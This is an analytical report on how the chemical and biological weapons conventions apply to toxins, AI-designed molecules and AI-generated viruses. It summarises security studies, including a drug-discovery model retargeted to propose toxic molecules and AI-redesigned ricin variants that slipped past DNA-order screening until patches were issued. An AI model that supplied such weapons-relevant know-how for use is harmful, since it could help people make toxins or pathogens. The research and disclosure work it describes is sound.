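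### Syria's ricin facility

The OPCW had already dealt with a toxin in Syria, which joined the CWC in 2013 after a nerve agent attack on its own population. Syria had signed the BTWC but not ratified it, so in practice only the CWC could require it to disclose a toxin programme.

According to Crowley and Dando, Syria's first declaration, in October 2013, did not give adequate information about its work on toxins. The United States and other members questioned whether the declaration was complete, and in April 2014 the OPCW set up a team to resolve the doubts. Later that year, Syria declared a facility at Al-Maliha for producing ricin, a poison from castor beans. It said it had disposed of all the ricin before the CWC took effect for Syria. In July 2018, the OPCW reported that its staff had verified the destruction of every chemical weapons production facility Syria had declared, including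 the one at Al-Maliha.

The process therefore revealed a hidden facility and confirmed that it no longer existed, but did not establish how much ricin Syria had made or what had happened to it. If Syria had still held a stockpile when it joined, it would have had to declare the location and quantity, and inspectors would have checked the stock and verified its destruction. Syria said the stock was already gone, so no such verification took place.

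The purpose of the ricin is also still disputed. Syria said it was for medical uses such as cancer research. Yet it declared Al-Maliha as a chemical weapons production facility, a category that excludes a single small-scale plant making such chemicals for permitted purposes. Syria may have accepted the label to end the argument, but Crowley and Dando ask why, if the work was medical, Syria did not prove it and carry on.

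Better answers may now be possible because the government responsible for the programme fell in December 2024. In November 2025, the UK government described efforts to find the former regime's weapons and resolve discrepancies in its declaration. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026) and verified the destruction of 42 chemical munitions in August. Investigators can now search sites with the new government's cooperation, but they would probably need records or witnesses to establish what happened to ricin that Syria said it had disposed of more than a decade earlier.

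### Why most toxins escape routine declaration

The CWC's schedules list only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, both in Schedule 1, which has the strictest rules. Some algae produce saxitoxin, and shellfish can accumulate it. Botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known and also a common medicine, is not on the schedules, and neither is epibatidine.

A state that holds any toxin as a weapon must declare and destroy it, whether or not the toxin is scheduled. Compliance depends on the state's honesty, as the Syrian case showed. Routine declarations are meant to help by showing inspectors what the state lawfully produces, but they contain very little information about unscheduled toxins.

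The only routine system that might include these toxins is the one for plants making unscheduled organic chemicals. Its thresholds of 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes for a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, are far above the amounts of toxin that anyone is likely to make. The ban applies however a toxin is made, but this system covers only chemicals "produced by synthesis". The Royal Society reported that some governments take this to exclude biological processes, so a plant that made hundreds of tonnes of a peptide in engineered cells might not have to declare it, while a plant that made the same amount by chemical reactions would.

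The members could add more toxins to the schedules, which the Royal Society noted would allow some verification in areas the BTWC also covers. But nature produces many toxins, chemists can alter them, and hospitals and laboratories use small amounts for legitimate work. A list long enough to be useful would create paperwork for many harmless users and still omit new variants. Inspecting more plants under the present rules would not help much either, because a small toxin laboratory would still be below the thresholds. The 2027 budget provides for a return to 241 industry inspections, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero.

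### Brain research with military participation

Without routine inspection, outsiders have to judge a country's work on toxins and bioregulators largely from what its scientists publish and what its government reports. CWC members must report their defensive programmes every year, and the BTWC encourages similar reports. Crowley and Dando do not think the public information is enough to settle doubts about many military laboratories.

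Crowley and Dando discuss China's national brain project more fully than their other examples. Scientists at military medical institutions and other defence-related facilities take part in much of the research. Chinese scientists, in the project and in related work, study orexin, serotonin and other bioregulators in flies, fish and mice. They also study cognition in monkeys, some of them genetically modified to reproduce human brain disorders. Crowley and Dando quote Palchik, Chen and Giordano (2017), who drew attention to a new agency linking the Chinese Academy of Sciences with the defence ministry, modelled on the US military's research agency DARPA.

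All of this is documented, but there is no documented plan to use the results against people's minds. The stated aims are medical, and armies have ordinary reasons to study the brain, since soldiers suffer head injuries. Crowley and Dando present hostile use as a risk. The University of Bradford's *Global action needed to prevent weaponisation of toxin and bioregulator research* gives more direct evidence of Chinese interest in chemicals that act on the brain. It reports that China developed an incapacitating weapon for use against individuals and that researchers had documented it in the military's possession, but it does not connect the weapon to the brain project.

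US defence agencies have funded some of the country's brain research. A US biodefence centre founded in 2004 also listed bioregulators among its planned subjects, along with new ways of delivering biological threats. Crowley and Dando write that the US has published enough to show a medical or protective purpose for much of its toxin research, but not for all of it. Critics also object to an apparent US view that the BTWC allows developing biological weapons for "threat assessment". Whistleblowers cited by Crowley and Dando said that in the 1980s the Soviet Union explored peptides capable of altering mood and thought as weapons. If they are right, Soviet aims were more openly hostile than those of the US. Crowley and Dando found no evidence that the Soviet Union developed or used such a weapon, but it is unclear whether all the work stopped when the country collapsed.

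The plainest statement of intent comes from Indian research on plants, not the brain. In 2018, scientists from India's defence research organisation and related bodies wrote that the BTWC had banned most disease-causing agents, and concluded that it was necessary to look in stinging plants for "future bio-weapon[s] for self-defense purposes". Their paper shows what they wanted, but not that the government had decided to build anything.

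### A gap in the law or in its implementation

The Indian scientists had misread the treaty. The BTWC bans toxins as well as germs, and its exception for protective purposes allows work on defences against such weapons, not using them in self-defence. Their mistake supports a common reply to Perry Robinson that the law already covers everything it needs to, but governments have failed to implement it.

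The Royal Society seminar largely took this view. It urged CWC members to reaffirm the treaty's comprehensive scope. It also called for closer coordination between the two treaties, including OPCW support for the BTWC's secretariat, which then had three people. It found that many scientists did not know their obligations under the CWC and recommended teaching them early in their training. The University of Bradford quotes Crowley as blaming both patchy implementation and limitations in the treaties' texts.

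The reply is right that the bans cover toxins from any source. It is less convincing about verification. Governments could settle the meaning of "produced by synthesis" and lower the CWC's thresholds, but applying the BTWC more diligently will not give it inspectors. Its members would have to agree on new measures, and a working group is trying to develop some for the 2027 review conference, according to the Lieber Institute. Unless the members agree, a government that suspects another of making toxin weapons will still have good reason to go to the OPCW first.

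## Toxic chemicals designed by AI

AI can propose poisons that nobody has described before, unlike Syria's ricin or the frog toxin in Navalny's samples. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins showed this in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. Urbina and Ekins worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug company in North Carolina. *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* (Hendrix, 2022) traces the study to a conference at Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which had invited the researchers to consider the security risks of new technology. The conference series brings scientists together with specialists in arms control and international security (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022, *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*).

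For the study, the researchers took the company's model for designing new medicines with low toxicity and made it look for highly toxic molecules instead. It proposed more than 40,000 in under six hours, according to Wilson (2025), a microbiologist at the University of Illinois. Most were new, and the model predicted that some would be more toxic than an established nerve agent. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presents the study as a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to discover drugs.

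The researchers did not synthesise any of the molecules, so the toxicity figures are only predictions. They also withheld the list for security reasons, so nobody else could check it. Marc-Michael Blum, the former OPCW official who doubted that an inspection would help in the Navalny case, was an early critic. In a chapter for SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, he sets out the main objection, which is that making and testing new agents would be unreliable and probably a waste of resources, because existing ones are toxic enough and relatively easy to make.

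The investor Vijay Pande dismissed the study for a different reason, saying that molecules are easily toxic and that an AI system finding toxic ones was nothing new or scary. Blum thinks this is misleading because a chemical weapon needs both exceptionally high toxicity and physical properties that let someone use it, and states stockpiled fewer than ten agents in significant quantities during the Cold War. But his argument also counts against alarm about the study, because if so few toxic chemicals make effective weapons, a list of 40,000 predictions is still far from an effective weapon.

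### Design tools and remote laboratories

In January 2025, Blum could find no public study devoted to assessing the risks of AI for chemical weapons, and no real case to learn from. That year the OPCW had a working group of fifteen specialists examine what AI means for the CWC, and the group published its findings in the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026). Chemists now use AI to propose molecules with chosen properties, plan how to make them and predict whether a reaction will work. Making a nerve agent has traditionally required long practical experience and hard-to-obtain chemicals and equipment. The working group concluded that planning tools can reduce the expertise and time needed, and that some suppliers of these tools do little or nothing to verify who uses them.

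The working group also looked at two kinds of automated laboratory. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet and robots at the provider's site carry out the experiment. The working group cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, that identified fifteen such organisations. In a self-driving laboratory, software also decides which experiment to run next. Teodoro Laino of IBM told the working group that his team's AI platform had been programming robotic synthesis equipment since 2019, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025).

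The OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025) records the view of members of the same group, in September 2025, that making and handling toxic chemicals still took "substantial human intervention and expertise", which limited the immediate risk. Zarka (2026), who interviewed experts for *Revolution or Evolution*, expects incremental rather than revolutionary gains for chemical weapons. A would-be attacker still has to acquire large amounts of precursor and handle it without an accident. Zarka adds that many actors have little reason to innovate when the old methods work.

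Zarka also writes that AI cannot teach practical expertise, but this claim is too strong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes general-purpose systems that give tailored advice on laboratory problems in real time, by video and audio. At the September meeting, Luke Rogers of On Demand Pharmaceuticals described software that guides people, including non-experts, through chemical synthesis. His company delivered about 12,000 doses of medicine in a six-month pilot. The working group discussed whether such software could be misused and noted that the initial design still requires an expert. However, other AI tools are making design easier.

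This would help some attackers more than others. Blum describes a 2018 case in Germany where a supporter of the Islamic State with no laboratory experience made a small amount of ricin from instructions that contacts had sent him online. Police arrested him before he could attack anyone, and Blum doubts that the planned weapon would have kept the toxin intact. An AI system could have provided the instructions instead, but it would not have solved that problem. The experts Zarka interviewed thought that states with strong technical programmes had the most to gain.

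Blum expects governments that are willing to erode the ban to favour irritants and incapacitating chemicals over highly lethal agents. AI could help them develop new irritants and incapacitants, and they could pass off the work as research on riot control agents or medicines. Disputes like the one over the Moscow theatre gas would then arise over chemicals that outsiders knew even less about.

### Unlisted chemicals and missing signs

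If a state made one of the 40,000 molecules to hurt people, it would have a chemical weapon, because the general purpose criterion also covers unlisted chemicals, as the OPCW notes. Novichok agents, which were developed without AI, are an earlier example. Their developers designed them to avoid matching listed compounds, according to *The Blurred Lines Between New Psychoactive Substances and Potential Chemical Weapons*. Whoever used one against Sergei Skripal in 2018 used a chemical weapon, even though the change adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1 did not take effect until 2020. The BTWC would also cover an AI-designed molecule, but only if it were a variant of a natural toxin.

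Detecting such a weapon is much harder than classifying it. Carolyn Browne, the OPCW's director of verification, told the AI working group in April 2025 that verification depends on what states declare. Inspectors visit a small proportion of the declared plants each year to check that the declarations are accurate and that Schedule 1 chemicals are absent from plants that should not have them. Almost a third of the members have not passed the laws they need to enforce the treaty, and Browne said this had led to significant under-reporting.

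The maker of a new molecule, like the maker of an unlisted toxin, could avoid routine declaration. Browne warned that advances in synthesis could let someone produce chemical warfare agents in amounts below the present thresholds, and questioned whether a system based on schedules could remain effective. The working group later wrote that thousands of potential compounds related to the known agents may be as lethal but lie outside current controls.

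Governments have therefore relied on other signs, such as purchases of precursors and specialised equipment. Less need for expertise would weaken some of these signs, because a programme that employs three chemists instead of thirty has fewer people to recruit and fewer who might talk. Remote work would weaken others, because a cloud laboratory buys supplies for all its customers together. A customer may live in another country and never buy a precursor or a piece of equipment. The working group concluded that monitoring purchases might then give only a partial picture.

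New warning signs would appear in computer records. The working group mentions repeated requests for highly toxic structures, attempts to hide a user's identity, and rapid work on new precursors with no clear commercial or research reason. An inspector who could read a cloud laboratory's records might learn more from them than from an ordinary chemist's notebook. But routine inspections cover declared chemical facilities, which a company that only runs design software does not have. Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI* points out that someone can design molecules on a computer anywhere, without the declarations and inspections that apply to chemical plants.

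A government could avoid using outside providers. Blum describes how it might set up a front company that claims to develop drugs, or buy a struggling start-up whose staff might not know the purpose of their work. Such a programme would be easiest to hide if the aim were assassination or sabotage, which takes only grams or kilograms of an agent. A battlefield programme also needs special munitions, storage and trained troops. AI does little to hide stockpiles of munitions, and Blum thinks the CWC's inspection tools work well at these stages.

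### Whether a model can be a weapon

A trained model and a file of predicted nerve agents would probably not count as chemical weapons under the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention that the OPCW publishes. Article II requires a toxic chemical to have a "chemical action on life processes", and a predicted structure has none because it only describes a chemical. It is not a precursor either, because a precursor is a chemical that takes part in a reaction. The same is true of a dataset that records how toxic thousands of substances are.

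The model doesn't release anything either, so it cannot be one of the munitions or devices in Article II. The only remaining category is equipment "specifically designed for use directly in connection with the employment" of those munitions and devices. The text does not settle whether software is equipment. Even if it is, employing a munition means using it, and a model that designs molecules is used long before then. Software written to control the release of a chemical from a munition would fit this category much better.

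The BTWC is slightly wider because it prohibits equipment designed to use biological agents or toxins for hostile purposes, even if the equipment does not serve a munition. But this prohibition does not cover a model that only designs toxins, since the model does not use them. Nor does a file containing a toxin's structure count as a toxin.

However, both treaties also prohibit conduct, which makes them much broader. Members may not "develop" these weapons, and that word would add nothing to the ban on production if development began only when a finished weapon existed. A government that trains a model to find poisons for its army is therefore developing chemical weapons, even though the model itself is not a chemical weapon. Blum agrees about the CWC, writing that developing chemical weapons violates it with or without AI. Neither treaty defines "develop", so it is uncertain when research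 becomes development.

The ban on assistance in Article I of the CWC, which FAS reproduces, covers helping "anyone" "in any way", and its wording does not limit assistance to chemicals or hardware. Article III of the BTWC also bans assistance "in any way", but it refers to helping states and international organisations, while the CWC's "anyone" includes private groups and individuals.

### A chatbot, a drug-discovery tool and a state's own model

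A general chatbot most clearly falls outside the definition of a weapon, because its maker did not design it specifically for chemical munitions. If a country has passed the criminal law that Article VII of the CWC requires, a person who uses the chatbot to plan a chemical attack breaks that law, but that customer's hostile aims do not make the company a weapons developer.

It is less clear whether a government assists that customer by allowing the chatbot on the market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that safeguards against harmful use have improved but are still imperfect. This is partly because, as Blum explains, a company can block direct questions about weapons fairly easily, but a question about spraying pesticide efficiently might come from a farmer or a terrorist. If permitting an imperfect product amounted to assistance, permitting chemistry textbooks would too.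 The ban makes sense only if the helper knows, or at least has good reason to suspect, what the other person is doing.

The BTWC gives a firmer basis for requiring safeguards, because Article IV requires states to prevent biological weapons as well as prohibit them. A government that knew a chatbot was guiding people through producing a toxin weapon, and did nothing, would struggle to show that it had taken the necessary measures. That failure to regulate would not make the chatbot itself a biological weapon.

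A drug-discovery tool that anyone can download is closer to the model in the 2022 study. Its designers want medicines, and the CWC permits medical and pharmaceutical work. The study shows how little someone may have to change to make such a tool design toxic chemicals instead. Urbina and his colleagues did not breach the ban, since they were investigating a risk to warn others and made no chemicals. A state laboratory that ran the same search to supply a weapons programme would be developing chemical weapons. The tool's publisher would not be responsible for that search if it knew nothing about it. But if it learned of the programme and kept giving technical support, national law should treat that support as assistance.

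The law is clearest when a defence ministry trains a model to find new chemical agents for use in war. The ministry is then developing chemical weapons, even if laboratory work has not begun. If it gave the model to an ally for the same purpose, it would also be assisting a prohibited activity, although it would not have transferred a chemical weapon. Blum notes that the EU's AI Act excludes military, defence and national security uses, so the treaties and the national laws that implement them matter more here.

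The ministry would probably say that it was preparing defences, and it might be telling the truth. The CWC permits work "directly related to protection against toxic chemicals", and the AI working group wants the OPCW to explore mapping chemicals similar to known agents so that inspectors can recognise new threats. A defensive laboratory and a weapons programme could hold identical datasets, so an investigator would need orders, budgets, test plans or witnesses to tell them apart. The quantity of an agent can cast doubt on a claim that it is for defence, but there is no comparable test for a file, because anyone can copy it without limit.

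### The case for a broader reading

A government could argue that this is too lenient, and that a model trained for a weapons programme should itself count as a prohibited weapon. The drafters chose open-ended bans so that new science would not create exceptions. They also banned stockpiling, because a state with a stockpile can attack at short notice. A state with thousands of designs and an automated laboratory ready to make the chemicals might not need a stockpile. The CWC's definition of a production facility might not cover such a laboratory, since it excludes facilities with a capacity of less than one tonne.

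*The LLM Mirage (2026)*, a paper on controls against the weaponisation of AI, supports a similar approach for AI in general. It recommends regulating AI systems by their intended use and foreseeable effects, not by the hardware used to train them. Taking the law of armed conflict as an example, it argues that states regulate chemical and biological agents because of their effects and not their physical characteristics. This is only partly true of the CWC, whose definition of a chemical weapon requires a chemical, or hardware for releasing or using one, as well as a hostile purpose.

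The broader reading would also create practical problems. States must destroy their chemical weapons. Inspectors can confirm this for nerve agent by watching it burn, but they have no way to confirm that a government has deleted every copy of a file. Countries would have to make it a crime to possess some models and datasets, even though toxicologists need much of the same data to keep medicines safe. A law that depended on what the owner planned to do with a file would be hard to apply fairly, particularly if the owner had never made or ordered a chemical.

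Other attempts to control software suggest that governments should name it if they want to restrict it. The Australia Group, in which 42 states and the EU coordinate export controls against chemical and biological weapons, restricts software only where its lists specify it. In January 2025 those lists did not mention AI. *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), a paper from the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes expanding the BTWC to incorporate digital threats to biology. The proposal implies some doubt that the present text covers them, although it may only be meant to remove uncertainty.

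The narrower reading fits the treaty's wording better, and it excludes less than it seems to, because the bans on development and assistance already cover the worst uses of a model. Its main weakness is that it leaves a gap after a weapons programme ends. A state that renounces chemical weapons must destroy its munitions and production facilities under inspection, but nothing in the CWC clearly requires it to delete the model used to design the agents or the model's training data. The state could keep both for defensive research and use them for weapons again if a later government changed its mind.

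## Viruses and proteins designed by AI

An AI model proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in 2022, but nobody made them. Biologists have since built viruses that AI designed, and some of them work. These viruses infect only bacteria, and the BTWC allows the research that produced them, but it would ban a virus designed in the same way to make people ill. The treaty is much less clear about work done before a weapon exists.

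### Sixteen new viruses

A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released a preprint about phages whose complete genomes were generated by AI. The journal *Science* published the work in August 2026 as *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used two genome language models, Evo 1 and Evo 2. These models learn patterns from DNA sequences, much as the model behind a chatbot learns patterns from text, and then generate new sequences.

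The researchers' template was ΦX174, a phage with eleven genes that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. The New York Times (2026) reports that Evo generated 700,000 candidate genomes. The team made DNA for 285 of the most promising, and 16 of those, about one in eighteen, produced working viruses. Nobody knows how many of the untested genomes would have worked.

When the researchers put all 16 new phages in a culture with ΦX174, three of them outcompeted ΦX174 and the other new phages. The team also tried a mixture of the new phages on two strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to ΦX174. The mixture overcame one strain after one round of regrowth and the other after two, while a mixture of natural phages had failed after five. This could matter for medicine, because bacteria that evolve resistance can defeat a treatment based on a single phage.

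The designs were not radically new. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford who was not involved, told The New York Times that they tend to be very similar to natural species and rely on the same biology. The genome of one phage is about 93% similar to known natural ones, and King and colleagues note that some guidelines treat anything below 95% as a new species. Even so, the result came sooner than some specialists might have expected. The preprint appeared nineteen months after scientists from 32 countries met in Trieste in February 2024 to simulate a scientific advisory body for the BTWC. The meeting's report, *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (InterAcademy Partnership, 2024), listed viruses and microbes among the systems too complex for protein design tools.

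It is uncertain how far the result carries over to viruses that infect people. ΦX174 has one of the smaller genomes known, with about 5,400 DNA letters, and biologists understand it unusually well. In Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*, Allison Berke of RAND said that researchers do not have a good sense of how fast the ability to design viruses is progressing. They also do not know whether a model would need data on a particular dangerous virus to reproduce it, or could do so with more general data.

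That second uncertainty affects the main safeguard in Evo. Its developers left viruses that infect people, animals, plants and fungi out of the original training data, and earlier tests showed that the model could not design such viruses. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called this exclusion commendable in a commentary quoted in Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*. They added that further training could partly undo the safeguard, and that nobody yet knows how easily or completely. Evo is open-source, so its developers cannot supervise what others do with it.

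### Redesigned toxins and DNA orders

A genome or protein designed on a computer is harmless until somebody makes it, and most laboratories buy their DNA from specialist companies. Many of these companies screen orders by comparing them with known sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this screening would catch proteins that AI had redesigned.

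The idea came from Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, he and Bruce Wittmann used freely available AI tools to generate thousands of variants of the toxin ricin on a computer. They compare the process to paraphrasing a sentence, because the protein's building blocks change while its shape stays much the same. Two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, helped test the variants against existing screening systems, which did not reliably detect them. Before publishing, the team told a small group of specialists about the problem, then wrote and distributed software patches. The patches greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work.

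The study showed a weakness in the screening, but it relied on computer predictions and so did not show that the variants were poisonous. A later laboratory study tested whether redesigned versions of harmless proteins still worked. Its results suggest that current tools may not be able to change a protein enough to evade patched screening software while keeping it functional.

Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. They cut 5,505 sequences, most of them redesigned, into about 700,000 fragments and ran these through four patched screening tools. Two tools detected even short fragments well without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. The researchers concluded that patched screening works against the design tools now in wide use. It would stop working if AI could produce functional proteins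 with almost no resemblance to natural ones. Screening software that predicts what a sequence does, whatever it looks like, is still in development.

Screening depends on a list, which the BTWC deliberately avoids. A supplier's software cannot detect a customer's purpose, so it has to look for resemblance to something already known to be dangerous. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* criticises new screening rules in several countries for this reason, and argues that somebody could in theory build a harmful construct without using any sequence from a pathogen. Specialists do not fully agree even about known organisms. In *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*, researchers ran 1.1 million sequences through four screening systems, which agreed on just over 80%. The researchers then drew up common criteria to settle the remaining cases.

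Companies that run chatbots have a different advantage, because they can see what a user asks for. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its chatbot, Claude, for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. The article, written by someone who works on AI and bioengineering, argues that AI already helps moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but cannot invent one from scratch or replace the supplies needed to make it. In a 2025 study, novices working in a real laboratory failed even with help from chatbots. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* summarises a later analysis by RAND and the non-profit SecureBio, which found that the chatbots often gave wrong advice. Better models make fewer mistakes, so the novices' failure is less reassuring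 than it first appears.

In November 2026, Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Part of the lab's job is to make sure AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon.

### Why an agent new to nature is covered

Article I of the BTWC applies to "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production". Because of the word "origin", a virus designed by a computer still counts as a virus under the treaty, and because of "method of production", so does one that a laboratory assembles from purchased DNA. The phrase "other biological agents" means the article applies to viruses whether or not they are considered microbes or living things. The article does not require an agent to have a name or a natural relative.

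The review conferences have confirmed this reading several times. In 1986, when genetic engineering was a new concern, the members declared that the treaty applies to all natural or artificially created agents and to synthetically produced analogues of toxins. A redesigned ricin that still poisons people is such an analogue. The 1996 conference mentioned genetic engineering and applications of genome studies. In 2006, the members extended the wording to all developments in the life sciences and other relevant fields of science, which is broad enough to include computing. The 2011 declaration on altered agents and their components, repeated in 2016, also helps cover AI-designed viruses, because a piece of DNA bought to assemble a weapon can be a component.

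The review conferences adopt these declarations by consensus, so Russia, China, Iran and the United States have all accepted that artificially created agents are covered, although the declarations are not amendments. The consensus gives them more legal weight than the OPCW's contested 2021 decision on aerosols. The 2022 conference did not agree on a new declaration, but no member has withdrawn from the earlier ones.

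The sixteen phages are therefore biological agents under Article I, and they are lawful because their purpose is medical and scientific. A government would break the treaty as soon as it began developing an equally new virus to attack an enemy's people or crops. A genome that exists only as a computer file is probably not an agent, just as a predicted nerve agent is not a chemical, but the file could be evidence of development.

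The test's limit on quantities works less well for viruses than for chemicals. A contagious virus multiplies, so a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory might both need only a few vials. The type of agent is therefore the better clue, but it is hard to judge when nobody has seen the agent before. Hanke raised this problem with The New York Times, asking, "What is the risk of what I've never seen before?"

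### Research, defence and development

The BTWC does not define when research becomes development, which leaves room for ordinary science. A virologist who asks an AI model which mutations might help a virus escape existing vaccines needs the answer to update those vaccines, but an attacker could use the same answer to make a virus that escapes them.

A project's purpose usually becomes clearer as the work goes on. Designing a genome on a computer, or making a small amount of a virus to see whether it functions, is consistent with many purposes. Work on how to spread a dangerous virus among people is much harder to explain as medicine, and filling a munition with it leaves no doubt that the purpose is a weapon. But a state that waits until then to complain may be too late. With AI, more of the work also happens in the early stages, when the evidence is most ambiguous.

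Article I's exception for protective purposes clearly covers work on detectors, masks and vaccines. It is less clear whether it covers threat assessment, in which a government tries out some of what an enemy might do. In September 2001, journalists revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon planned to reproduce an anthrax strain that Russian scientists had genetically modified. The US government said the projects were defensive. Critics answered that Article I separately bans equipment designed to deliver agents for hostile purposes, and that this part has no exception for protection. The government's best reply was that a bomblet built for testing defences is not designed for hostile purposes, but the treaty's members have never settled the point.

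AI will make this dispute harder to resolve. A defence laboratory could use a model to predict which viruses an enemy might design, but it would have to make some of them to test the predictions. This work has a reasonable justification, since doctors cannot prepare a vaccine against a threat that nobody has imagined. But the anthrax project concerned a strain that already existed in Russia. A laboratory that makes a dangerous virus known only from its own computer creates the threat it says it is defending against, and a rival government would have good reason to suspect its motives. Studying designs on a computer fits the word "protective" fairly well, but making an agent more dangerous than any that an enemy is known to have does not, unless the laboratory can show that it could not prepare the defence in a safer way.

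National rules set a similar limit and leave a similar gap. In July 2026, the US National Institutes of Health introduced a policy that bars experiments to make biological agents more harmful. The agency told The New York Times that the policy does not prohibit research done on computers "unless it involves an entity of concern". Smallpox is clearly such an entity, but Hanke said there is no consensus on how to judge a virus designed by an AI model.

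### How the treaty affects a private user

The BTWC can apply to a student who designs a virus at home only through the national measures that Article IV requires. Britain's Biological Weapons Act of 1974, for example, makes it a crime for anyone to develop or keep an agent of a type and in a quantity that has no peaceful justification. This test is copied from the treaty and applies wherever the agent came from, so a British court would not need a new law to convict someone who had made an AI-designed virus as a weapon. In 2004, the UN Security Council also required every state, whether or not it has joined the BTWC, to outlaw biological weapons in private hands.

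Prevention is harder, partly because most screening is voluntary. In *Closing the implementation gap*, Peresson and Stadler (2026) find that voluntary schemes leave gaps, particularly among smaller suppliers and for benchtop machines that let a laboratory print its own DNA. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed the EU Biotech Act, which would require suppliers to check both the order and the customer. Peresson and Stadler cite a RAND Europe estimate that compulsory screening across the EU would bring benefits of €4.6 billion a year, compared with €193 million for voluntary measures. These figures depend heavily on guesses about how often an attack or accident would otherwise happen, but the difference between them is large.

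The United States has also imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts praised with reservations, according to Homeland Security Newswire. A bill before the Senate in October 2026, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require companies that make and sell synthetic DNA to screen orders. Coller supports the bill in *We Aren’t Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats*, but warns that it would have to fail only once for harm to follow. He also wants a permanent programme to produce vaccines and treatments quickly.

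Article IV does not mention DNA suppliers, and a state that does nothing about DNA orders may not be in clear breach. But its claim to be preventing biological weapons gets weaker every year. A government could once have said that compulsory screening was unnecessary because few people could use the DNA, but that is getting harder to argue as design gets easier and workable screening software is available for free.

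### Declarations that nobody checks

The BTWC has no inspectors, and talks on a binding verification protocol collapsed in 2001. Since 1987, its members have exchanged annual declarations called confidence-building measures. These cover high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. Members have agreed to submit the declarations, but the treaty's text does not require them to. In most years before the 2020s, fewer than half submitted one, and a government may keep its declaration from the public.

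The returns are useful mainly when compared over time. If a laboratory disappears from the list, or a defence programme grows without explanation, other governments have a reason to ask questions. An honest return can also keep suspicion from growing. But a return contains only what a government chooses to report. The Soviet Union filed declarations in the late 1980s while it was running a vast secret weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992.

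The forms also suit an older kind of biology. A company that designs genomes on computers and orders DNA by post may have no high-security laboratory, defence contract or vaccine factory, so its government may not have to declare its work. AI research within a national defence programme should appear on the forms if the government describes the programme fully. Two British institutions, VERTIC and King's College London, tested the forms by mapping hypothetical routes to a biological weapon, listing the signs each would produce and comparing these with what the forms would capture. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that the exercise revealed gaps.

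Governments are now discussing changes to the forms. In August 2026, a working group on strengthening the treaty agreed on draft wording that balances proposals for new declarations with other voluntary measures, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Russia wants existing proposals from states considered, including its own for declarations about military laboratories abroad. The wording will count only if the members accept the group's whole report.

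### The proposal to verify the treaty with AI

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BTWC by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He linked the proposal to the Covid-19 pandemic, which he blamed on reckless experiments abroad, and said that many countries were continuing risky research on biological weapons and man-made pathogens. He hoped that the UN would play a constructive part. He did not explain what data the system would examine, who would run it or what would happen if it detected a possible violation.

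A year later, the treaty still had no formal verification system. The working group has drafted a list of topics for future talks on verification, and its members had agreed on almost all of it by the end of their August session. According to CBW Events, the US delegation raised questions there about the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification. The United States could support AI monitoring and still oppose a binding system. But a voluntary system would be least likely to examine the states that most worry the others, because those states could refuse to supply data.

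The scientists who met in Trieste thought AI might do three narrower jobs well: increasing confidence in compliance, helping investigators trace the source of an agent, and picking out unusual outbreaks of disease. They also warned that AI tools can be biased or wrong with no sign of which results to trust, and that a tool would have to be validated and its findings explained before governments could base decisions on them. These problems are a serious obstacle for a system that everyone is supposed to trust. A government accused of cheating on the basis of a US-built model would dispute the model, the data and the motives of whoever had trained it.

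The most concrete work is VERIBIO, a project at two universities in Hamburg that is studying how to monitor industrial fermentation without exposing a company's trade secrets. UNIDIR describes an AI model that learns the normal "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain and raises an alarm if the process departs from it, which could mean that somebody has substituted a strain that makes a harmful agent. The research is at an early stage, and the method would not detect undeclared factories. If the research succeeds, it could make inspections of declared factories less intrusive and so ease one long-standing objection to them, the fear that they would expose commercial secrets.

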